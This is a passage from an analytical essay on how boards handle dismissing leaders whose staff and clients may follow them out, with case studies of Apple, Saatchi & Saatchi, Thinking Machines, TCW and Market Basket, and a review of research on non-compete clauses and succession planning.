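A former leader who stays on as chairman may also discourage the successor from changing his policies. This did not happen at Apple, where Sculley announced within weeks of the reorganisation that the company would open the Macintosh to outside hardware and software makers, which Jobs had resisted. But Sculley secured that freedom by cutting Jobs off from the business almost entirely, which convinced Jobs that he had no future there. A board that wants to keep the former leader content and leave the successor free has to find the former leader worthwhile work that the successor doesn't need to control.

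Keeping Jobs as chairman gave Apple one protection, because a chairman owes the company loyalty. A corporate lawyer quoted in *Apple Board Fuming at Steve Jobs* thought that hiring people away from a company while still chairing it was an obvious conflict. If Apple had ended all his roles in May, Jobs could have begun recruiting in June with less legal risk.

### Jobs's return and the judgement of 1985

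NeXT's $6,500 computer failed in the market, and the company later became a software business. On 20 December 1996 Apple announced that it would buy NeXT for $400 million, according to Fortune (2016). Computerwoche, a German trade magazine, gives the price as $427 million. Jobs returned as an adviser to the chief executive, Gil Amelio, and became interim chief executive in 1997 after Amelio's removal. His return differed from Altman's reversal because it came 11 years later, did not result from pressure left over from 1985, and put him in a post he had never held.

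Weber (2010), in *John Sculley, Why I Fired Steve Jobs*, points out that few people condemned the board's decision at the time. The directors had to choose between Sculley and Jobs, a 30-year-old division head who was missing his targets and wanted to cut the price of a slow-selling machine while advertising it heavily. The decision looks foolish in hindsight because Jobs later launched the iPhone and Apple became the most valuable technology company in the world.

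The directors' choice was reasonable given what they knew. Apple made its first quarterly loss, $17.2 million, between April and June, largely because of a $40 million charge for layoffs and factory closures. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Bitter Split at Apple Comes to Light* that the company expected to earn $12 million to $15 million in the following quarter, though cost-cutting accounted for much of the improvement. Jobs told Lubenow that he was probably not the best person to lead Apple to sales of five or ten billion dollars. The failure of his computer at NeXT, where he was in charge, is some further evidence for the directors' view.

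Jobs may also have changed while he was away from Apple. According to a 1997 New York Times article, reprinted in part by Poynter (2014), he said he was a different person from the one who left in 1985. Cain argues in his book that the years away taught Jobs how to work with others. If so, keeping him in 1985 would not have been enough to give Apple the leader he later became.

Part of the case against the board could have been made in 1985. The whole personal computer industry was in a slump, and Jenter and Kanaan's work on dismissed chief executives suggests that boards tend to blame individuals for industry-wide downturns. Some insiders warned that Apple was cutting out its own heart. Jobs was also right to promote the Macintosh for desktop publishing. From 1986 it sold well for that use, with the laser printer Apple had introduced while he ran the division. Sculley replies that the computers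 of early 1985 were too slow for desktop publishing, and that Apple needed the income from the Apple II until they improved. He accepts that Jobs had the right idea but defends the board on timing, which was the question the directors had to decide.

Sculley's later regrets mostly concern how Apple divided the work. He told Weber that perhaps Jobs should have been chief executive and Sculley president, and that a good board would have settled this beforehand. He told Greelish that he had not appreciated what losing the division would mean to Jobs, who had created it, but that Apple had no choice about strategy. Jobs was harsher in a 1996 documentary quoted by Mac History, saying that he had hired the wrong man and that Sculley had destroyed everything Jobs had spent ten years working for.

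In January 1986, just before the lawsuit ended, Sculley said he hoped Jobs would one day be welcome at Apple again. Seven years later, when Sculley wanted to leave and the board had sent him to find a buyer for the company, he did not think to call Jobs.

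## Saatchi &amp; Saatchi, 1994–95: a removed chairman takes clients and colleagues

The board of the British advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi removed Maurice Saatchi as chairman in December 1994. Colleagues left with him, as five employees had left Apple with Steve Jobs nine years earlier, but so did clients. By May 1995, his new agency had won five of the group's large accounts.

### The shareholders' campaign

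Maurice and his brother Charles founded the agency in 1970, and by the 1980s it was the largest in the world. They bought other agencies aggressively until a recession struck, and in 1992 the group lost almost £600 million. By then, long-standing investors had lost 98% of the original value of their shares, according to German (1995), in *Saatchi boss meets clients to head off Charles's wrath*. Maurice owned little more than 0.5% of the company, so he had too few votes to protect himself.

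Late in 1994 Maurice Saatchi sought share options worth £5 million. David Herro, a fund manager at Harris Associates in Chicago, led the opposition. German (1994) reported in *Dissidents force out Maurice Saatchi* that Herro's group claimed the support of more than 40% of the shares and threatened to call an extraordinary general meeting if the directors did not force Maurice out. Shareholders of a British company can remove directors at such a meeting by a simple majority. The board consulted its large investors, who held 70% to 80% of the shares, and almost all of them sided with Herro.

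The directors gave way to the shareholders on 16 December and removed Maurice as chairman. One director said in Hosking and Hellier's *Saatchi* (1995) that they had nearly removed him in March, but that the chief executive, Charles Scott, had saved him. In Taylor's terms, the shareholders had made it more uncomfortable for the directors to keep Maurice than to dismiss him.

Like Apple's directors, Saatchi's directors tried to keep the founder in a smaller job. They offered to make Maurice joint president with Charles and chairman of Saatchi & Saatchi Worldwide, one of the group's agencies. They set a deadline of 3 January and, on 30 December, added a £100,000 pay rise, according to the timetable in The Independent's *Saatchi issues writs against Maurice and other defectors*. Shortly before Christmas, The Independent had remarked that the predicted client defections had not happened. On the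 day of the deadline, Maurice wrote to the company secretary: "Please inform Mr Herro that I do not accept his offer." In the letter, printed in The Media Leader's *Maurice Saatchi Quits*, he also complained that the affair had put long client relationships at risk.

### Who followed him

Senior executives Jeremy Sinclair, Bill Muirhead and David Kershaw resigned on 9 January. According to *Saatchi in crisis as top trio quit* (Shepherd, 1995), they blamed interference by the big shareholders. Sinclair's departure was especially awkward because the board had made him acting chairman in Maurice's place without making sure that he would defend its decision to remove Maurice.

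Two days later four more executives resigned, Maurice launched his agency, and British Airways and Mirror Group, a newspaper publisher, gave notice that they were leaving. The next evening he met 40 of the old agency's staff at his London home. Most of them worked on the British Airways account, whose manager had already resigned to join him, as Shepherd reported in *Maurice stages a talent raid*.

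British Airways held a contest for its account between the two Saatchi agencies and two others, and announced in May that Maurice's had won. Hotten's *Maurice stays BA's favourite* (1995) put the account at £60 million a year, while Horsman's *Qantas bails out* (1995) cited a figure of £80 million from the trade weekly Campaign. These figures are billings, the amount a client spends on advertising through an agency, which keeps only a fraction of it. British Airways brought in about 1% of the group's £700 million revenue.

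| Client | Reported size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £60m–£80m a year | Moved to Maurice's agency |
| Qantas, part-owned by British Airways | £40m | Moved to Maurice's agency |
| Dixons, an electronics retailer | £40m | Moved most of its business to Maurice's agency |
| Gallaher (tobacco) and Mirror Group | – | Moved to Maurice's agency |
| Mars | over $400m a year | Left for three other agencies |
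| Procter & Gamble and Toyota | – | Stayed |

The most expensive loss was Mars. Analysts quoted in Shepherd's *Mars to leave Saatchi* (1995) estimated that the account produced £30 million of revenue and £12 million of profit. Mars gave its business to D'Arcy Masius Benton & Bowles, Grey and BBDO. A Mars executive told Marketing Week, in *Mars' media to stay at Zenith* (1995), that management changes at Saatchi had prompted the move. A dismissal can therefore lose a company more business than the departing leader gains. A client may leave because people it trusted have gone, or because it dislikes the turmoil, without wanting to follow those who left.

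### What the defections cost

The shares fell 38%, from 156p before Maurice's removal to 97p at the close on 12 January. With roughly 215 million shares in issue, that cut the company's market value by about £125 million. The shares dipped to 94.5p when Mars left.

The group, which had renamed itself Cordiant, made a pre-tax loss of £22.6 million in 1995 after a profit of £32.4 million in 1994. But the loss included £20.3 million of exceptional costs such as redundancies, and trading profit rose from £44.5 million to £48.6 million, according to Marketing Week's *Cordiant posts losses in wake of Saatchi split* (1996). The defections had cost the group almost 6% of its revenue, most of which it had already replaced. It had also needed a rescue, in which it sold new shares at 60p each. By March 1997 it had reported an annual profit of £41.8 million and its shares had recovered to 113.5p, according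 to Stevenson's *Cordiant rewards shareholders* (1997).

The director quoted by Hosking and Hellier believed the group had been losing money on British Airways anyway. He had an interest in playing down the damage, but the later accounts support him to some extent. The directors had done real harm to the company in its first year without Maurice, though much less than January's share price suggested.

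The board never reinstated Maurice Saatchi. The investors who had demanded his removal owned most of the company, and Scott, who was already running it, publicly defended the decision. Most of the staff and the largest remaining clients stayed.

### The lawsuits

No contract barred Maurice from competing with the group, which weakened its position in court. The three executives' contracts barred them from competing for at least a year. On 12 January the group sued all four for conspiring to damage its business and asked the High Court to stop the three executives from joining a competitor.

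Maurice's barrister argued that he could lawfully recruit every employee of his old firm as long as nobody broke a contract, according to The Media Leader's *Maurice Allowed To Poach Saatchi Staff Court Is Told*. On 13 February the judge refused an injunction, calling the application an attempt to get "relief by the back door", Gleeson (1995) reported in *Maurice wins Saatchi victory*. The next day the company sued the brothers for $40 million they had earned from an investment in Adidas, according to Marketing Week's *Saatchi plc sues brothers over $40m Adidas 'fee'* (1995). Meanwhile a court order limited the three executives to preparing for their new jobs until a hearing in June.

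The two sides settled in May. Cordiant dropped the Adidas claim, paid some of the brothers' legal costs and released the three executives from the end of the month. According to Horsman (1995), in *Saatchi agrees peace terms*, the brothers promised not to solicit Cordiant's clients or staff until the end of the year. Reports conflict on severance. The Media Leader's *Saatchi Agreement* reports that Maurice gave up his claim, but Horsman's *Client loss worsens Cordiant woe* (1995) reports that Cordiant paid £3.1 million to Maurice and other departing executives.

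Cordiant obtained Maurice's promise only after British Airways had gone. It could have bargained for one in December, when he had 30 months left on his contract and a claim to about £500,000. A negotiated exit that paid him not to compete for a year would probably have cost less than the defections, if he had been willing to accept it.

### When a threat to leave is credible

Maurice had a strong outside option because other people were prepared to move with him. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's present job is worth 3 to him, a job elsewhere is worth 2 if he goes alone, and it is worth 5 if his team and clients come too. The board could cut the value of his present job by almost a third without losing him if he had to leave alone, but he would leave even an unchanged job if the others would come with him.

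Each decision also affects the others. Sinclair had more reason to resign if Maurice was going to start an agency, and British Airways had more reason to reconsider once Sinclair had gone. This is how *p*, the chance that others follow in the test set out earlier, can rise so quickly after an announcement.

A threat to leave is credible when the leader has somewhere to go, when the valuable assets are people or relationships rather than things the company owns, such as a mine or a patent, and when those people are legally free to move. An advertising agency almost fully meets the second condition, because its clients can leave at a few months' notice. Maurice Saatchi had been on good terms for years with Sir Colin Marshall of British Airways, according to The Independent's *Contest for BA account nears climax*.

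People who follow a departing leader can join a new firm, as they did with Jobs at NeXT and with the fund manager Jeffrey Gundlach in 2009, or an existing company, such as Microsoft, which offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023. Maurice's agency had only 40 people in London and needed an alliance with Publicis, a French group, to serve clients abroad. That may be part of why Procter & Gamble and Toyota, which needed a worldwide network, stayed with Cordiant.

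### Do stars perform as well after they move?

In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares, at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars who changed employer did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Boards and competitors, however, both tend to assume that a star will perform as well at a new employer.

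The published version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, reports that the decline was greatest among analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Analysts who took colleagues with them or joined a better firm showed no significant decline.

A board should therefore worry less about a star leaving alone than about one leaving with a team, because a star who leaves alone loses part of what made them valuable. A leader who knows this has a strong reason to recruit colleagues. The evidence is limited because analysts chose whether to move and with whom, and a team that another bank wants to hire whole may already have been unusually good. Writing research reports also differs from running a company or keeping a client.

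### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period. Studies of American companies find such clauses in roughly 60% to 70% of senior executives' contracts. They limit where a dismissed executive can work next, so they should make dismissal safer for the board.

Kini, Williams and Yin (2021), in *CEO noncompete agreements, job risk, and compensation*, tested this with contracts collected by hand for 1992 to 2014. Poor performance was more strongly linked to departure among chief executives who had signed a non-compete. To separate the effect of the clauses from the kind of company that uses them, the researchers compared states that changed their enforcement rules at different times. Companies used the clauses more often when a departing chief executive could do them greater harm. Where the law made the clauses easier to enforce,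 chief executives also received higher total pay and more incentive pay, which suggests that they demand more pay for the extra risk.

Garmaise (2011), in *Ties That Truly Bind*, also used differences in state law and found that executives moved less where enforcement was tougher. Unlike Kini and colleagues, however, he found that these executives were paid less, with a larger share of their pay as salary. The results may differ because Kini and colleagues recorded which chief executives had signed a clause, so they could detect a pay premium that an average across all executives would hide. Both studies find that enforceable clauses reduce executives' moves, but they disagree on whether executives or companies bear the cost.

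In the United States, the rules on non-competes vary by state. California voids nearly all of them for employees, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, tried to ban non-competes nationwide in April 2024, with limited exceptions for senior executives, but a Texas court struck the rule down before it took effect. On 5 September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to abandon its appeals, as Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* explains. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the rule would have cancelled thirty million contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The commission can still challenge individual agreements.

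Executives who recruit colleagues for a new business while still in office risk a lawsuit for breach of duty, like Apple's against Jobs, even if they have no non-compete, though they may generally plan the business in private. English courts can also intervene after a coordinated exit. David Scott left the bank UBS to set up Vestra, a wealth manager, and 23 more of the bank's staff announced that they were joining it. Scott's own restrictions had expired, but UBS still won an injunction temporarily restricting Vestra's dealings with the bank's clients, according to Pinsent Masons, by arguing that the staff had secretly organised the move in breach of their duties. Such an injunction can remove an unfair head start, but it cannot force anyone to return.

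### Thinking Machines, January 2026

AI companies are vulnerable to team departures because much of their value lies in a few researchers whom competitors badly want. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with former colleagues. The company raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that it had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later, OpenAI said it had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Sam Schoenholz and co-founder Luke Metz.

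The companies gave different explanations. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a person who spoke to The Information. A source told WIRED (*Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*) that she dismissed him before she knew he was going to OpenAI, and that the company later asked internally whether he had shared confidential information with competitors. Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment, and the allegation remains unproven.

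Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the hiring had been under way for several weeks. In a memo to staff, she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. Simo also said OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. The two accounts differ on why Murati fired Zoph, but much of both could be true, since OpenAI could have been negotiating with him for weeks without Murati knowing where he planned to go.

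At OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, so the three kept working as a team. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, reported that two more researchers were leaving the next day, at least one of them for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason and that unclear product plans had frustrated some staff. Kahn and Goldman also point to the larger companies' computing power. Because the staff had reasons to leave that did not depend on Zoph's dismissal, it would be wrong to attribute all five departures to it.

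Murati announced Zoph's departure and named his successor as chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, in the same post. Having a successor immediately did not stop the others from leaving. Zoph left OpenAI after five months, as Field (2026) reported in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*.

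## TCW, 2009: dismissing a star fund manager with a successor already hired

Jeffrey Gundlach was chief investment officer of TCW, a Los Angeles company that manages money for pension funds and other investors. He was never its chief executive, and management dismissed him on 4 December 2009. TCW's chief executive, Marc Stern, expected resignations and arranged to buy a rival firm to replace Gundlach's team, whereas Saatchi & Saatchi's directors had offered Maurice Saatchi a smaller job and hoped he would take it. More than 40 employees still followed Gundlach, and clients withdrew $25 billion within two months, but TCW survived and Gundlach did not return.

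### A manager with 60% of the assets

Gundlach's bond group managed more than 60% of TCW's roughly $110 billion in assets in late 2009. Stern later told a jury that losing him would be "like cutting off your right arm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW chief defends firing of star bond manager*. Gundlach had no signed contract, so he could resign at any time, and California would not have enforced a non-compete clause against him.

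TCW's structure encouraged this dependence. The Los Angeles Times' *TCW under pressure to perform after split* describes how the firm recruited talented managers, let each run a group almost as a separate business, supplied the marketing and split the fees with them. Gundlach earned $135 million between 2005 and 2009, by TCW's count.

He expected far more. In 2007 and 2008 he had set up funds to buy mortgage securities that had collapsed in price, and negotiated 60% of their performance fees (the manager's cut of the profits) for himself and his group, according to Bloomberg News' *TCW Wins Verdict Against Gundlach for Breaching Fiduciary Duty*. The funds did better than anyone had expected. DoubleLine Capital, the firm Gundlach founded after his dismissal, estimated the future fees due under the agreement at $600 million to $1.25 billion.

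TCW said it dismissed Gundlach because he had threatened to leave and take his team. Gundlach said TCW and its owner, the French bank Société Générale, wanted to avoid paying him. His lawyers showed the jury an October 2009 report in which Stern estimated that replacing Gundlach would save $50 million a year, a figure Stern said rested on "certain assumptions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW's plan to fire exec disputed* (2011). Both motives may have been real, since the agreement that made Gundlach expensive to keep gave TCW a reason to replace him with someone cheaper.

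### Six months of preparation

Early in 2009 Société Générale announced that it wanted to leave asset management, and Gundlach talked to a competitor, Western Asset Management, about moving his funds there. In June TCW's chief executive resigned and the bank brought back Stern, who had retired as president in 2005. Gundlach and other fund managers wanted a management committee instead.

Gundlach suspected from the start that Stern wanted to replace him as head of the group with his deputy, Philip Barach. "The war is on," he wrote on 29 May, in an email quoted in International Business Times' *Gundlach*. Whether or not Stern planned this, Barach was an obvious internal successor, but he later left with Gundlach.

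Days before he took over, Stern began a contingency plan called Project G. According to International Business Times' *TCW CEO offered to be sacrificial lamb for Gundlach*, the plan was to persuade Gundlach to stay and to find a firm specialising in mortgage securities that could step in if he left. On 1 August Stern told a Société Générale executive that he was not optimistic about an agreement and that "we may have to move to Plan B". Notes from a meeting on 27 August included the sentence "Unfortunately, we've had to terminate JG for cause". Stern denied in court that anyone had been drafting a press release.

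A week later, at a meeting on 3 September, Gundlach's senior colleagues threatened to leave if TCW fired him. International Business Times' *TCW monitored Gundlach's emails before firing* reported that Stern testified the meeting made him wonder what else he did not know, and that he asked his lawyers to monitor Gundlach's email. The threat gave TCW good reason to think that *p*, the chance that others would follow Gundlach out, was high, and that promoting one of his colleagues might not work.

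Gundlach was making preparations too, and each side's precautions gave the other a reason to take more. He testified that he registered a shell company and looked for offices in late 2009 because he feared being fired. But Trust Company of the West (2010), the TCW company that brought the lawsuits, alleged in a complaint against DoubleLine's mutual funds that Gundlach and several colleagues had secretly copied its software, trading records and details of 24,000 client contacts, starting by September.

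On 4 December TCW (2009) announced that it had agreed to buy Metropolitan West Asset Management (MetWest), which had more than 115 employees and managed about $30 billion, mostly in bonds. It also announced that Gundlach had lost his job and his seat on TCW's board. The purchase still needed regulatory approval and closed the following February. Because clients needed someone to manage their money in the meantime, nearly 30 of MetWest's investment professionals joined TCW the same day and took over Gundlach's portfolios.

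Stern had also considered letting Gundlach keep part of his role. He testified that he hoped Gundlach would keep running a fund for the US Treasury's programme to buy troubled mortgage securities, which would help him "save face", according to International Business Times' *TCW kept Gundlach in dark before termination*. Gundlach opened DoubleLine ten days after his dismissal.

### What left and what stayed

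The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that about 15 of the 65 people in the bond department had left within days, some perhaps involuntarily. By early January, about 40 had joined DoubleLine. A TCW spokeswoman told the newspaper, in *More brain drain from TCW* (2009), that the firm had "fully expected some resignations" and had hired the MetWest staff for that reason.

Clients withdrew money almost as quickly. TCW's largest mutual fund shrank from $12 billion to $6.2 billion by the end of December. By 31 January clients had withdrawn about $25 billion from the firm as a whole, more than a fifth of its assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW clients pulled $25 billion after firm fired star bond manager* (2010). TCW then reported total assets of $115 billion, more than before the dismissal, but $31 billion of that had come with MetWest.

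Most of the money did not follow Gundlach. He had predicted that DoubleLine might manage $50 billion by the end of 2010. That July it had about $3.7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out on his own, Gundlach falls short of his projections* (2010), even though its main fund was performing well. As with Mars and Saatchi & Saatchi, some clients wanted to leave the old firm without joining the new one. DoubleLine also could not offer mutual funds until April, and by then many investors had presumably put their money elsewhere.

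Nobody can know what TCW would have lost without MetWest, but the figures set some limits. Gundlach had overseen about $70 billion. If all the withdrawals came from his accounts, about $45 billion stayed:

70 − 25 = 45

That is the most the preparation could have saved in those two months, on the assumption that every one of his clients would otherwise have left. If only half would have left, it saved

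35 − 25 = 10, or $10 billion

The true figure depends on how many clients stayed because of MetWest and how many were slow to move. Mutual-fund investors, who can sell on any business day, withdrew about half their money even with MetWest in charge. Gundlach's other clients withdrew at most about a third ($19 billion of the remaining $58 billion). Many of them were pension funds and other institutions, which usually take months to choose a new manager, so the new team had time to win them over. Eric Jacobson, who analysed bond funds at the research firm Morningstar, thought TCW "could have imploded" without MetWest. By July 2010 the old flagship fund was beating 85% of its competitors for the year and taking in new money.

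Even with MetWest as a successor, TCW had to drop out of the Treasury programme because Gundlach's dismissal triggered a key-man clause, a term that gives investors special rights if a named person leaves, as Private Funds CFO's *TCW sues fired CIO for alleged theft of client information* (2010) reported. Such a clause applies however good the successor is. TCW would have had to renegotiate it beforehand, but Stern admitted that the firm had not told the Treasury it was worried about losing Gundlach.

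The dismissal may not have saved money either. Stern's $50 million a year would have covered the lost fees only if TCW had been earning less than 0.2% a year on the $25 billion. This calculation leaves out the price of MetWest, including the 7.5% of TCW's shares that Société Générale gave MetWest's principals.

Neither side clearly won the lawsuits. In September 2011 a jury found that Gundlach had breached his duty to TCW and misappropriated its trade secrets, but awarded TCW nothing for the breach. It also ordered TCW to pay Gundlach and three colleagues $66.7 million in wages. TCW had sought up to $566 million. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that TCW was still asking a judge for $89 million over the trade secrets when the two sides settled that December on undisclosed terms.

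Gundlach's lawyers used the Project G emails and notes to argue that TCW had decided to push him out long before the threats it gave as its reason. A company that plans for an executive's departure should expect the executive's lawyers to see those plans if the dismissal leads to a lawsuit.

### Plans, stand-ins and successors

Many companies that say they have a succession plan fall short of succession readiness, because no particular person could take over at once.

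A written succession plan describes how the board would choose a successor. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) reprints examples from company filings. In one, from 2010, the bank First Bancorp set out five steps, from reviewing its strategy to coaching promising employees. Such plans never name candidates publicly, and a board may follow every step without having anyone who could start next week.

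An emergency plan keeps the company running by providing a stand-in. Hershey's plan specified who would chair the board if the chairman died or left, and who would lead the search for a permanent successor. The interim chief executive would be one of the company's officers. But a stand-in has less authority than a permanent chief executive, because employees and clients do not know how long the stand-in's decisions will last. The stand-in may also want the old leader back, which mattered at OpenAI in 2023.

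TCW had a successor ready in Tad Rivelle, MetWest's chief investment officer. He had run bond portfolios for years, brought his own staff and did not depend on anyone loyal to Gundlach. Most of the bond team left anyway, so having him ready did little to reduce *p*. But it did reduce *L*, the loss from their leaving, because clients who stayed still had experienced managers.

A ready successor also makes a threat of dismissal believable. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its chief executive and would be worth 105 under the right replacement, and that the change costs 1 in severance and fees. If the board has nobody lined up and the company would lose 8 during the search, dismissal leaves it worse off even if no one follows the chief executive out:

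105 − 100 − 1 − 8 = −4

A chief executive who knows this can ignore the board's warnings. With a successor ready, the board loses nothing to a search and the same change is worth 4, so dismissal is worthwhile if the board expects to lose less than 4 through departures. The board may not have to dismiss anyone, because a chief executive who believes the warning has a reason to change course.

An announced dismissal is harder to reverse when the company has already hired a successor. To bring Gundlach back, TCW would have had to take his portfolios away from people it had just hired and perhaps abandon the purchase of their firm. Employees who see this have less to gain from threatening to resign.

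### Why an incumbent may prevent a successor from emerging

Good results strengthen a chief executive's position against the board, and so does the lack of a plausible replacement. An insecure chief executive can keep able deputies away from the directors, divide responsibilities so that nobody else learns the whole business, or make a strong deputy's life unpleasant.

Boards often ask the chief executive who should come next. At Sysco, a food distributor, the chief executive gave the board periodic assessments of the senior executives who might succeed him. Hershey's board was to consider the chief executive's annual recommendation when choosing a stand-in. This is sensible because the chief executive knows the candidates best, but it means directors learn about possible successors from the person they may need to replace.

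Cvijanović and colleagues found the pattern one would expect if entrenched chief executives resist succession planning. They used some 33,600 yearly observations of American companies and accounted for size, age and performance. Companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to disclose a succession plan if the chief executive was among the fifth with the largest shareholdings, and about 2 points less likely for each doubling of the chief executive's tenure. A board with 10 percentage points more independent directors was 2.4 points more likely to have a plan. These differences are noticeable because only 16.4% of companies disclosed a plan in an average year. But they do not prove resistance, because a board that is happy with a long-serving chief executive may see no need to hurry.

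### Does planning help?

The same study examined 3,280 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2010 at companies in the S&P 500 and its two sister indexes of smaller companies. It counted a company as having a plan only if it had disclosed one at least a year earlier and referred to it when the change came. Of the changes, 12.9% met that standard. To avoid comparing large, well-run companies with everyone else, the researchers matched 427 of these changes with 1,103 at companies in the same industry and year that seemed about as likely to adopt a plan.

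Investors were less uncertain about companies that had a plan, as measured by volatility, the size of the swings in a company's share price. In the year of the change, annual volatility averaged 43% at companies with plans and 52% at the rest. Much of that gap reflected other differences between the companies, and it narrowed to 4.8 percentage points in the matched sample with further adjustments.

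Companies with succession plans were also 8.1 percentage points less likely to have an interim chief executive. The average across all the changes studied was about 20%. These figures count any successor who left within a year as interim, including permanent appointments that failed quickly. New chief executives stayed about 11% longer at companies with plans.

The results on dismissals are harder to interpret. Among the matched companies, forced departures were 5.6 percentage points less common at those with succession plans, which seems odd if planning makes boards readier to fire. Cvijanović and colleagues think that boards with plans watch performance continuously and so need fewer abrupt dismissals. Another possible explanation is that the study counted retirements announced less than six months ahead as forced. A board with a plan can give longer notice, so a departure under the same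 pressure may be counted as an ordinary retirement.

The researchers also conclude that planning makes boards quicker to remove poor performers, but their estimates only partly support this. Before American disclosure rules changed at the end of 2006, a share price that lagged the market by 50 percentage points raised the chance of a forced departure by 2.9 points at companies with plans and 2.0 points at others. Afterwards the increases were about 3.0 and 4.3 points, so companies without plans had become more responsive. When the researchers measured performance by profits instead, companies with plans were more responsive in both periods.

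A company is also more likely to mention its succession plan after a smooth change than after a chaotic one, and a company that abandoned its plan counts as having had none. Both would make planning look more effective than it is. The study provides better evidence about procedures than about people. Volatility was not significantly lower at companies that had a president or chief operating officer younger than the chief executive, which is a rough sign of an heir.

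Surveys show a similar gap between having a written succession plan and being ready to replace a leader. In a 2014 survey cited by Cvijanović and colleagues, American directors judged only 17% of their companies effective at succession planning. In 2019, about 70% of companies answering a Conference Board survey had a written plan. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure a change in readiness.

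### The cost of naming an heir

Naming a successor can cause the trouble it is meant to prevent. *Psychological Pitfalls of CEO Succession*, by the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, warns that merely mentioning succession can start a "horse race" in which groups form around the likely candidates, colleagues stop sharing information, and some executives decide to leave if the wrong person wins. The firm sells advice on succession and bases this warning on experience rather than data, but the mechanism is plausible, because an executive who has lost the race has less reason to stay and competitors know whom to recruit.

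Cvijanović and colleagues found no sign that succession planning itself drives executives away. After a change of chief executive, other top executives were 10 percentage points less likely to leave at companies with succession plans than at matched companies without them. But the published plans named nobody, so this finding doesn't show what happens when a board announces an heir.

A chosen successor can also tire of waiting, or demand a guarantee that provokes the incumbent, as Jean-Louis Gassée did at Apple. A board can avoid some of this by keeping the successor secret, but then it can't use the choice to reassure employees or clients until the day of the dismissal. An incumbent who suspects there is a successor may also start preparing to leave, as Gundlach says he did.

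Hiring from outside avoids a contest among deputies and works even if all of them side with the incumbent. But TCW could do it only because a complete team with a strong record was for sale in the same city. Few companies could find such a replacement for the people they most fear losing.

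## Market Basket, 2014 and 2025: the same executive dismissed twice by his board

In June 2014 the board of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Workers and customers brought the business close to collapse, and by the end of August he had his job back. A different board dismissed him in September 2025. That time staff kept working, a court upheld the decision, and he did not return.

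Market Basket's two dismissals come closer to a repeated experiment than most cases do, because they involved the same executive and much the same complaint. But the conditions were not identical, since the 2025 board had studied what happened to the 2014 board.

### 2014: a walkout and a buyout

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company. Arthur T. Demoulas's branch held 49.5%, and the branch led by his cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, held 50.5%. Arthur T. still had majority support until a relative who usually backed him switched sides. Arthur S.'s branch then replaced two directors, and the new majority dismissed Arthur T. on 23 June, complaining that he had refused to give the board information or meet its members. Two outsiders, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, became joint chief executives.

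Warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering fresh food, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. Customers stayed away, some in protest and others because the shelves were bare. A former director remembered every store eventually closing, but Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* describes stores that stayed open with few shoppers. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy, according to *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the Delaware judgment on the 2025 dismissal.

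The people who followed Maurice Saatchi and Jeffrey Gundlach took jobs elsewhere, and most were not going to return. Market Basket's workers had no rival firm to join. Instead, they stopped work and offered to start again if Demoulas came back, so the owners could recover most of what they were losing by letting him return.

The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire joined the negotiations. In August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, which valued the whole company at about $3.2 billion:

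1.6 ÷ 0.505 = 3.17

The buyers financed the purchase with debt to be repaid from the company's earnings. Demoulas got his job back because the owners who had wanted him out sold their shares, not because the directors who dismissed him had changed their minds.

Demoulas has always said he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

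### A new majority

The buyout left Demoulas with 28.4% of the company. Each of his sisters, Frances Kettenbach, Glorianne Farnham and Caren Pasquale, had 20.4%, and a trust for the siblings' children had the rest. The sisters together held 61.2%, a larger majority than the cousins had ever had, so Demoulas did not have enough votes to protect the post he had regained.

The sisters supported him at first but came to feel shut out. Glorianne wrote to him in 2020 with modest requests, such as that he attend the annual shareholders' meeting and tell the other owners about new stores. He ignored them. Between 2019 and 2023 the sisters put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steven Collins, an investor; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, a property executive. Demoulas would not give Collins or Hachigian his mobile number and told them he did not use email or text messages.

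He was also the only manager who attended board meetings. When Collins asked him to bring the "head merchant", he replied that he was the head merchant. He told the board that his daughter or son, both in their early thirties, would succeed him, but refused to let either of them present to the directors. Caren testified that he had once slammed his hands down and said that "the best succession plan is no succession plan". He denied it, but Laster did not find the denial credible.

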